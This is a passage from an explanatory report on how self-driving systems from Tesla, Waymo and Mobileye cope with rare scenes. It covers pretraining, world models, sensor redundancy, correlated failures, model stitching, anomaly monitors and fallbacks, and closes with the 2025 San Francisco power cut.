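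Waymo uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. It is built with Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space could drive past the flames. The vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo says that such models are too slow to control a car in real time and "lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own", so it uses their output as hints for a faster network that combines camera, lidar and radar data.

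The largest models are too big to run on the car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do, a process called distillation. Waymo says the students retain the teachers' superior performance, but it gives no comparison on rare scenes, where a student has the fewest examples to learn from.

Elluswamy offered Tesla's launch in China as evidence that a large model can handle unfamiliar places. He said the first version was trained with "literally zero China data". In one of his videos, a Tesla meets an oncoming car on a narrow mountain road and reverses a long way until there is room to pass. The videos show that the system can sometimes handle such situations, but they don't show how often it fails, and Elluswamy acknowledged that he had picked many successes. Roads in China also have much in common with roads elsewhere, so they were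 only partly unfamiliar to the system.

Tesla extended its use of pretraining in FSD version 15, which it began to release on 21 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports that Tesla trained a new part of the network, which processes camera images, on millions of internet videos. Tesla says this part reduced the rate of critical interventions, in which a person has to take over, by a factor of 25. It did not publish the starting rate or the underlying data. Electrek estimates the new rate at one critical intervention in about 50,000 miles, which would put the old rate at about one in 2,000. Even with the data, a single rate for all driving would not show how much of the gain came from unfamiliar scenes.

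### Generated scenes

Developers can also simulate rare events with a world model, a network that generates what the sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. Tesla trains its world model on the same recordings as its driving network, but the driving network takes in a scene and produces an action, while the world model takes in both a scene and an action and produces the next scene.

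Engineers connect the two so that the car drives through generated video. Elluswamy showed an old failure in which the car passed too close to a pedestrian. When Tesla replayed the scene with a newer network, the car moved over earlier. In another example, engineers altered an ordinary recording so that a neighbouring vehicle cut across the car's path, and kept everything else the same.

A model trained only on a company's own driving may contain little information about things its fleet has never encountered. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model to address this. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Waymo's demonstrations include an elephant on the road, a tornado, a person dressed as a T-rex and a flooded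 cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change what the Waymo car does, to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. Or they can describe a change, such as fog or dusk, in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded at the same place.

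The model has to predict the elephant's lidar readings because Waymo's fleet has never scanned a real elephant. If the predictions are systematically wrong, for example about how the animal's skin reflects the laser, a driving system could learn to recognise generated elephants better than real ones. Waymo's announcement shows what the model can generate but gives no measurements of how closely its rare scenes match reality. As with Tesla's triggers, someone also has to think of most of these scenes before asking for them.

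### A controlled test of pretraining

The companies' demonstrations don't separate the effect of pretraining from everything else in their systems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, came closer to doing so with a benchmark called navdream. They wanted to know whether a planner that fails in the rain fails because of the rain or because the rainy recordings come from more difficult roads. They wrote the probability of a scene with appearance A and geometry G as

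P(A, G) = P(A | G) × P(G)

and changed only the appearance. An image-generating model called Flux repainted 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk, dappled light, motion blur and a faded photograph. The road and the other vehicles stayed in nearly the same positions, so the correct path was the same in every version.

The researchers tested three end-to-end planners. One, LTF, predicts a single path directly. DiffusionDrive starts with rough candidate paths and refines them, while GTRS-Dense scores a large set of fixed paths and picks the best. The score for each planned path was

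score = (product of penalty terms) × (weighted average of other terms)

The penalties cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The other terms include progress, lane keeping and comfort. The penalties multiply the other terms, so a comfortable path that leaves the road still scores badly.

Each planner came in three versions. The first used its usual vision network, trained on ordinary driving images. The second also trained on images in five of the repainted styles. The third replaced the vision network with DINOv3, a large model pretrained on images without human labels. The researchers froze DINOv3, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the parts that turn its output into a path. All the tests used the five styles that no version had trained on.

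| Planner | Usual vision network | With five extra styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (−10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (−3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (−1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (−7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (−5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (−0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (−5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (−3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (−0.7%) |

*Scores on the original images → scores on the repainted images*

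The frozen DINOv3 model removed most of the loss without training on any repainted scenes, and it worked better than adding the extra training images. This is good evidence for pretraining, but DINOv3 is also much larger than the networks it replaced, so its size may explain part of the gain.

A further experiment, which used a smaller version of DINOv3 with LTF, is less favourable to retraining. The researchers compared a frozen version of DINOv3 with one fine-tuned on the driving data. Fine-tuning raised the score slightly on the standard test of ordinary scenes, from 86.4 to 86.8, but lowered it on the repainted scenes, from 84.5 to 79.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model rely on textures and other peculiarities of the driving dataset. A developer who adapts a broadly pretrained model to driving may therefore lose some of the robustness that made it attractive.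 Tesla and Waymo both train on far more varied driving data than this experiment used, which might reduce the loss.

The repainted scenes contain no new objects and no familiar objects in odd places, so the result does not extend to kangaroos or signs on billboards. On a separate set of difficult scenes, the frozen model improved the planners less evenly. LTF's score rose from 25.2 to 30.4 and DiffusionDrive's from 27.1 to 33.1, but GTRS-Dense's rose only from 45.4 to 46.7. The navdream test was open-loop, so the researchers scored each path against a recording and the car never had to follow it.

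### Do the largest models see well enough?

Pretraining can cover the scenes that a fleet has missed only if the pretrained models see accurately. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 leading general-purpose models and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were another recurring cause.

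Longer reasoning did little to improve reliability on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, reasoned at greater length, its reliability score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Waymo's system, for example, uses a slower model to reason about strange scenes. If that model misreads an officer's hand signal, reasoning for longer may not correct the error.

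Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every variant six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The chance that they would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all, averaged 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

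The two kinds of failure have different consequences for a car. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A typical object detector gives the same output for the same pixels, so it lacks this source of variation. But a car never receives exactly the same image twice, so sensitivity to small changes still matters, as it did in the stop-sign simulations by Vassilev and colleagues. Later frames can correct a mistake that lasts for only one frame. A scene that the network misreads every time is more dangerous. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

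Results from other tests are mixed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failed answers to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved facts that a picture implies but does not show. In *FlowBench* (2026), however, leading models judged distances better than people did. When asked whether objects lay within a given distance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%, although they answered different sets of questions. Poor spatial perception is therefore not a general property of large models.

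These results don't measure how often a self-driving car would make errors on the road. Kelly and colleagues chose questions because earlier models had failed them, and many of their pictures were AI-generated. The models saw single images and had no lidar, map or special training on roads. Waymo treats weak spatial awareness as a known limitation and relies on its faster network to locate objects.

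Supporters can also point to rapidly rising scores. On the visual questions, the chance of getting all 16 answers right rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. Better training evidently can improve perception in general-purpose models. Determining whether it does the same for a car's rarest scenes requires failure rates for those scenes, which neither Tesla's 25-fold figure nor Waymo's overall crash record provides.

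## The view that safety should come from independent sensors and separate components

A perception network will misread some scenes however much driving it has trained on. Supporters of a second view plan for these errors by giving the car sensors that fail in different conditions, so that one can detect what another misses. They also divide the software into components that engineers can inspect, test and repair one at a time. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and Waymo both argue for several kinds of sensor but combine them differently.

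### Separate channels or fused sensors

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with two perception channels. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye ran a separate fleet of development cars for each channel to make sure either could drive a car on its own. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, compared the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

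Waymo feeds camera, lidar and radar data into one network, the encoder, which produces a single description of the scene. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, said the sensors are "not backups to each other", according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). A system that combines sensor data may detect a pedestrian from a faint shape in the camera image and a few lidar points, even when neither would be enough alone. Mobileye's separate channels lose some of that benefit, but the company can test each channel on its own.

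Waymo (2026) says that its lidar and radar also serve as backups when a camera's view is limited. Dolgov showed a car that used its other sensors to drive back to the depot after it caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't remove.

### What each sensor loses

In darkness a camera receives too little light, and in glare, light scattered inside its lens hides faint differences in brightness. Neither condition affects lidar or radar much, because they send out their own signals. Fog and rain affect lidar, because water droplets reflect some of its pulses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from Mobileye, notes that a camera in bad weather may miss an object, while a lidar may report one that is not there.

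| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Loses detail in unlit areas | Little affected | Little affected |
| Glare | Loses contrast | Little affected | Little affected |
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Weaker returns and phantom points | Little affected |
| Heavy rain | Loses contrast; drops on the lens | Weaker returns, phantom points from spray | Slightly weaker returns |

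Dense fog can weaken a camera and a lidar at once. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its intensity. If fog reduces visibility to 50 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 5% of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse has to travel to the object and back, so the fog lets through only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of its light. The camera doesn't necessarily see further, though, because a lidar can detect very weak returns.

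Radar waves are much longer than the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. But radar shows less detail, and irrelevant metal objects can produce false detections.

Waymo's public evidence on these differences consists mostly of selected scenes. Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image showed almost nothing, but lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, describes videos in which lidar detected people about to step into the road before the cameras did. Waymo also told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. The videos show that lidar can detect people whom cameras miss or detect later, but they don't show how often this happens.

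### How much a second channel helps

Suppose that each of two channels misses 1 object in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same object is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000 and fail independently, the chance that both miss an object is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. If the second channel instead misses 5% of the objects that the first misses, the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. Each channel tested alone would still miss 1 object in 1,000, so only a test of both on the same scenes would reveal the difference.

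Mobileye's 2017 paper used this kind of reasoning to reduce the amount of testing. Its target was one dangerous perception error per billion hours of driving. To confirm that rate directly, a developer would need more than a billion hours of recordings, equivalent to a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The paper proposed three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If p is the highest rate at which any subsystem misses a danger or reports a phantom one, then

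P(dangerous error) ≤ 6 × c × p²

Here c is how many times more often two subsystems may fail together than they would if they were independent. If c is small, each subsystem needs only around 100,000 hours of testing. That figure changes greatly if two subsystems share a fixed proportion of their failures.

| Assumption | Highest error rate allowed in each subsystem |
|---|---|
| Independent failures (c = 1) | 1 in 77,000 hours |
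| Joint failures 50 times as common (c = 50) | 1 in 550,000 hours |
| Any two subsystems share 5% of their failures, however rare those become | 1 in 300 million hours |

The last two rows both start from a 5% overlap, which gives c = 50 when each channel misses 1 object in 1,000. As engineers make the channels more reliable, c stays at 50 only if shared failures decline much faster than the others. If shared failures remain 5% of the total, most of the saving in test data disappears.

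The paper argues that c is likely to be small because sensors tend to fail in different ways. In fog, a camera may miss an object while a lidar detects one that isn't there. These are different types of error, so they don't count as a joint miss. A lidar that reports danger everywhere would also make the car slow down. These reasons are plausible, but the paper did not measure c.

Independence is also difficult to measure. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated that proving two channels are close enough to independent would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Separate channels can make a car safer without this proof, but they don't provide a way to show how safe it is with much less data.

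### Why separate channels fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on small pictures and checked whether both made mistakes on the same ones. They measured this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two networks always fail together. For two channels with the same low error rate p,

P(both miss) ≈ ρ × p + p²

On handwritten letters, the errors of networks trained on the same pictures had a correlation of 0.71. Training the networks on separate pictures reduced it to 0.58. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, separate training pictures reduced the correlation from about 0.73 to 0.65. Using a different network design or different starting weights made almost no difference. If two channels each missed 1 object in 1,000 and their errors had a correlation of 0.58, about 1 object in 1,700 would be missed by both, so the second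 channel would bring little benefit.

The researchers then imitated different sensors by giving each network a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This lowered the correlation more, but the errors were still far from independent. A camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so these correlations are not estimates for a car. But they show that a developer can't assume that two networks will fail independently just because they were built separately.

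Shared training labels are one reason even different sensors may fail together. If the same people or the same automatic system label the data for both channels, any consistent mistake ends up in both. For example, if people in wheelchairs are labelled as stationary objects, both networks may learn to expect that they won't move.

A shared map can have a similar effect. If roadworks have moved a lane and the map still shows the old one, both channels can locate the car correctly but place it in the wrong lane. Waymo's validation layer may have this problem with missed objects. If it checks a proposed path against the encoder's list of objects, it can't detect that the path leads towards a pedestrian missing from the list.

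Extra sensors help least when the system detects an object correctly but misinterprets its meaning, which Mobileye's paper lists as a separate type of error. In the case of the lorry carrying traffic lights, lidar confirms that the lights are solid objects, and radar can show that they are moving at the same speed as the lorry. That speed helps only if the software can use it to work out that the lights don't control a junction. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and it also failed at interpretation rather than detection.

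Some information comes from only one type of sensor. Waymo relies on cameras to read signs and tell the colour of a traffic light. If the camera network mistakes red for green, lidar and radar provide no independent check on the colour.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's leaders argue that more sensors can make a car less safe. In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar cause "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, according to Electrek (2025). Waymo has since operated driverless cars on a growing network of freeways, so that part of his argument was wrong. But handling disagreement between sensors is a real design problem.

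Suppose two independent channels each miss 1 danger in 1,000 and raise a false alarm in 1 safe situation in 1,000. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects a danger, it misses only 1 danger in 1,000,000 but brakes unnecessarily in about 1 safe situation in 500. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses about 1 danger in 500 but brakes unnecessarily in only 1 safe situation in 1,000,000. With a third such channel and a majority vote, both error rates are about 1 in 333,000. Shashua said in a 2025 presentation that unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can trigger braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*.

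Voting doesn't work for every decision. In Mobileye's example, one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight. Mobileye instead has a primary system propose a path, a guardian check it, and a fallback system supply another path if the guardian rejects the first. Waymo's encoder learns from data how much weight to give each sensor. Both approaches answer Musk's question, but each adds software that can be wrong. Removing a sensor avoids the disagreement, but also loses the warning that there may be a problem. Tesla drivers continued to report false braking after the company removed radar.

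Tesla's second argument is that people built roads for drivers who rely on sight. Karpathy called vision both necessary and sufficient for human driving, according to *Tesla “Full Self Driving” 10.69.3*, a forum post about a 2022 interview. Elluswamy likewise said in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that the cameras already provide enough information, New India Abroad reported. Waymo's videos don't disprove this, because an image that looks black to an audience may still contain detail that software can extract, but no software can recover what lies behind a leaf on the lens.

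Tesla's third argument is that extra hardware adds cost and complexity. *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* summarises Karpathy's view that each added sensor complicates the software, the supply chain and the systems that collect and process data. A developer has to record, align and label the readings of every sensor, and may have to collect new data when the hardware changes. Because cameras are cheap, Tesla can put the same equipment in every car it sells and gather rare scenes from millions of vehicles. The cost argument may weaken with time, since Waymo says that each generation of its sensors has been much cheaper than the last.

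Dolgov accepts that people can drive with their eyes alone and that cameras suffice for driver assistance, but he argues that a driverless car should be much safer than a human driver, and that with weak sensors the "safety curve" will "[flatten] out way too early". Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort, so rapid early progress is a poor guide to where a system will stop improving. But Waymo has not published such a curve for a camera-only car. Comparing Waymo's road record with Tesla's can't test his claim either, because by August 2026 Waymo had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver and Tesla 380,000, and their systems also differ in maps, training and where they operate.

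### Does a separate component confine a repair?

This view also holds that engineers can fix one component without changing the others. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says that the company develops and refines perception, planning and control independently. But Waymo, which once had separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, found that this "modular spaghetti" became impossible to maintain as the system grew. It now uses fewer, larger models.

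How far the effects of a repair spread depends on what the components send each other. If a detector sends the planner a list of objects, "cyclist, 20 metres ahead" means the same before and after an update. The planner may still respond badly if engineers tuned it to the old detector's output, but they can read the message. Waymo also passes learned numerical representations, or embeddings, between its components, and the individual numbers in these have no fixed meaning. After retraining, a network may represent the same cyclist with entirely different numbers.

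*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when engineers replace a perception network but not the driving policy, which turns the network's embedding into driving commands. In a simulator, the car had to turn right at a junction without traffic lights and merge into dense traffic. The driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane. The original system scored 98.58.

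The researchers then retrained the same perception network on the same data from a different random start. The new network mapped the road and nearby vehicles almost as well as the old one, scoring 0.586 compared with 0.593. But when they connected it to the unchanged policy, the driving score fell to 34.91, because the policy had not been trained to use the new network's outputs.

One solution is to retrain the policy, which then needs testing again. Li and colleagues instead inserted a small layer between the two networks to convert the new numbers into the old form, a technique called model stitching. They tried two versions. The linear one multiplies the new embedding z by a table of weights A and adds a set of constants b:

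converted embedding = A × z + b

The researchers chose A and b to bring the converted embeddings as close as possible to the old ones on 2,048 matched examples. The other version is a convolutional layer that works on a grid representing the area around the car. At each grid point, it combines 32 input numbers into 32 new ones. The researchers froze both networks and trained only this layer, using labelled scenes from the simulator.

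| Change to the perception network | No repair | Policy retrained | Linear layer | Convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different sensor layout | 15.31 | 97.56 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real roads, used in the simulator | 34.76 | 35.10 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

*Driving scores, compared with 98.58 for the original system*

In the hardest case, the perception network had learned from real roads and the policy from the simulator. The convolutional layer kept over 91% of the original driving score, while retraining the policy barely helped. Part of the gain may come from the labelled simulator scenes, which taught the layer something about the new images as well as how to convert the numbers. Training the layer for the different sensor layout took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining the policy, and required no further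 practice driving in the simulator.

These results come from one driving scenario and from large changes to the perception network. Fine-tuning a network on a few hundred new scenes would probably alter its embeddings less than retraining it from scratch. The scores are also averages, so even a score of 98.51 could include runs that the car used to complete and now fails. Engineers therefore still have to test the whole system, even when an alignment layer spares them from retraining the policy.

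Mobileye's separate channels limit the effects of a repair better, because an update to the camera network leaves the radar and lidar networks unchanged. The update can still change how often both channels fail together. Suppose it halves the camera channel's misses from 1 in 1,000 objects to 1 in 2,000, but the other channel, though unchanged, misses 15% of the objects the camera still misses, compared with 5% before the update. The chance that both miss an object then rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 13,000.

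## The view that a car should notice the unfamiliar and fall back to something safe

A car can avoid hitting a kangaroo without identifying it. If its software can tell that the object ahead is unlike anything in the training data, the car can slow down, stop or ask a person for help. More driving data and extra sensors make errors rarer, but some scenes will still cause them, and supporters of this view want a safeguard for those scenes. Elhafsi and colleagues argue that in safety-critical uses it is unacceptable to let failures happen and hope to fix them later. They want a monitor that warns of problems while the car is driving. Such a monitor scores how unfamiliar the scene is, and the car switches to a fallback when the score crosses a threshold.

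### Scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax output:

maximum softmax score = largest of p(1), p(2), …, p(K)

The monitor raises an alarm if this score is too low. It would miss the kangaroo that the classifier labelled a pedestrian with 94% confidence. The energy score also takes account of how large the raw scores are:

energy = −log[exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

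A lower energy means a more familiar input. The kangaroo's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, and the clear pedestrian's scores of 9, 6 and 5 give −9.07, so a threshold of −6 would separate them. But a kangaroo that strongly resembled a pedestrian could produce high raw scores, and the energy score would also fail to flag it.

Other methods look at the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before it produces the class scores. If the training images have average features μ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features z is

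distance = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary across the training images and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training images hardly differ. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, instead look for the most similar scene in the robot's past experience:

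score = −(highest cosine similarity between the new scene and any stored scene)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes scored below it. About 5% of future ordinary scenes would then trigger a false alarm, provided that they resemble the stored ones.

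A developer can also train several networks, an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. If M networks give a class the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄, then

disagreement = (1/M) × [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²]

Networks that agree on the training data may disagree on inputs far from it. But Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlated errors, which suggests that the networks may also make the same mistake. The car also has to run all of them.

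Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary roads, it should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly:

reconstruction error = sum of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)² over all pixels

*AD4AD* (2026), a driving benchmark, reports that in practice autoencoders often rebuild unfamiliar objects with surprisingly little error. Most camera-based methods for driving instead build on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The classes are typically the 19 from Cityscapes, a collection of street images. The monitor marks the pixels that fit none of them, so the planner can locate the unknown object.

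### Results on road images

*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares methods on RoadAnomaly, 60 road images containing objects outside the 19 classes. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the pixels of unknown objects above all other pixels, and a perfect ranking scores 100. The false-alarm column gives the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels.

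| Method | Average precision | False alarms at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|
| OodDINO | 95.21 | 2.11% |
| RbA (2023) | 90.28 | 4.92% |
| Mask2Anomaly (2024) | 79.70 | 13.45% |
| PEBAL (2022) | 45.10 | 44.58% |

The best methods have improved greatly since 2022, but 2.11% of a two-million-pixel image is still about 42,000 pixels, so further software has to decide which of the flagged patches are objects. The test images are also a poor guide to ordinary driving. *AD4AD* points out that Fishyscapes uses artificial anomalies, Lost and Found has too little variety of roads, and RoadAnomaly21, a later dataset, contains only images with anomalies. RoadAnomaly21 therefore can't show how often a car would raise an alarm on an uneventful trip.

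### Familiar objects in strange arrangements

If a billboard shows a good photograph of a stop sign, the pictured sign gets a high softmax score and a low energy. Its features lie close to those of real signs, an ensemble agrees on the label, and an autoencoder rebuilds it well. These methods measure how familiar the image or its parts look, but the car's mistake comes from the relation between the sign and the billboard.

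Elhafsi and colleagues proposed using a large language model to reason about such relations. They recreated the billboard and the lorry carrying traffic lights in a driving simulator, and added strange objects such as an elephant and an aeroplane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases such as "stop sign on a billboard". The language model worked through the list step by step to assess whether anything on it might cause the car to misread the scene. For comparison, the researchers tested the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, a measure of the object detector's uncertainty.

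| | Language model | Mahalanobis distance | SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards or posters caught | 94% | 31% | 13% |
| Traffic lights on lorries caught | 84% | 47% | 63% |
| Strange objects caught | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| All anomalies caught | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| False alarms on ordinary drives | 37% | 5% | 5% |

The comparison favours the language model, because the other two methods were limited to 5% false alarms and would have caught more anomalies with looser thresholds. Many of the language model's false alarms began with the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the model caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate on ordinary drives fell to 10%.

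The language model flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD flagged 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

Later systems gave the images directly to vision-language models. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) gave a model real road images and had it describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before it judged the whole scene. With one Google model, this raised the share of anomalies caught from 62% to 90%. They then used the method to label images, corrected many of the labels by hand, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on them. The small model caught 91% of anomalies, 97% of its alarms were correct, and it took only 0.08 seconds per image.

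Speeding up a safety monitor can make it less reliable. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the response time of a vision-language model from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing its weights with fewer bits. One such compression method, NF4, was competitive on still images but caught only 10.6% of anomalies on video, so a developer who tested it only on still images would not have discovered the problem.

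An unusual scene isn't a problem if the car handles it correctly, so Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the car's action as well as the scene. Their model processes all but the last 2.5 seconds of a video and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. A second step compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 AI-generated clips, the system flagged 77% of wrong actions and 12% of correct ones.

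In a variant with hand-picked cut-off times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. Failing to react is usually the more dangerous error. The median response time was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, so this version could review a drive afterwards but not prevent a crash.

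### Why most alarms would be false

Brusnicki and colleagues tested their model on equal numbers of normal and anomalous images. On the road, anomalies are far rarer, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary scenes. A million scenes contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises 5% × 999,900, or about 50,000, false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

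P(unfamiliar, given an alarm) = 95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.19%

or about 1 in 527. If the detector checks one scene per second, the car gets three false alarms a minute.

Brusnicki and colleagues' small model caught 91% of the anomalies in the test, and 97% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 2.8% of the normal images. The table applies the 91% and 2.8% rates to the same million scenes.

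| Detector | Unfamiliar scenes caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues' small model | 91 | 28,000 | 0.3% |
| 95% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The model's false-alarm rate might be lower on everyday roads, because even its normal test images came from a collection of difficult scenes. But the rate would have to be about 300 times lower for half of the model's alarms to be real.

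Developers can filter the alarms by requiring each one to persist for several frames, although a puzzling shadow may persist as well. They can also pass each alarm to a slower, more capable model, as Sinha and colleagues do. In their test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 correctly called for a fallback in 89% of hazardous anomalies and wrongly in 10% of harmless ones. If those rates held here, and every unfamiliar scene were hazardous, the second check would leave about 85 real alarms and 5,000 false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does after each alarm.

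### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is the mildest response, and it gives a slow model time to respond. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason through a scene, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 250 metres. Their controller continuously plans the normal route and several escape routes. After an alarm, it chooses only movements that keep those escape routes available until the model responds, so the vehicle usually slows down. In 500 simulated drone flights, with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing place that the model chose. A controller that did not account for the delay did so in 23% of flights.

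Stopping is safe only in the right place. In the simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, every misread billboard and lorry made the car stop somewhere dangerous, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway. A monitor that responded to the same scenes by stopping the car in its lane would cause the failure it was meant to prevent. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that identifies suitable stopping places while the robot is still operating normally, then quickly plans a path to one of them after an alarm.

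A driverless taxi can also get help from a person. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it automatically contacts a remote worker, who gives advice but does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This is a sensible way to handle rare uncertainty, as long as few cars need help at the same time.

Finally, the company can keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly by limiting the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, hours and speeds in which a driving system is meant to work. It can exclude heavy snow or certain roads from the start, or narrow the domain later, as Waymo did when it suspended driverless freeway rides in November 2026.

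Conditions can also change while the cars are out. That same month, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm, but only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). No practical limit on roads or weather would exclude a lorry carrying traffic lights.

### The San Francisco power cut

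On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable difficulty in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

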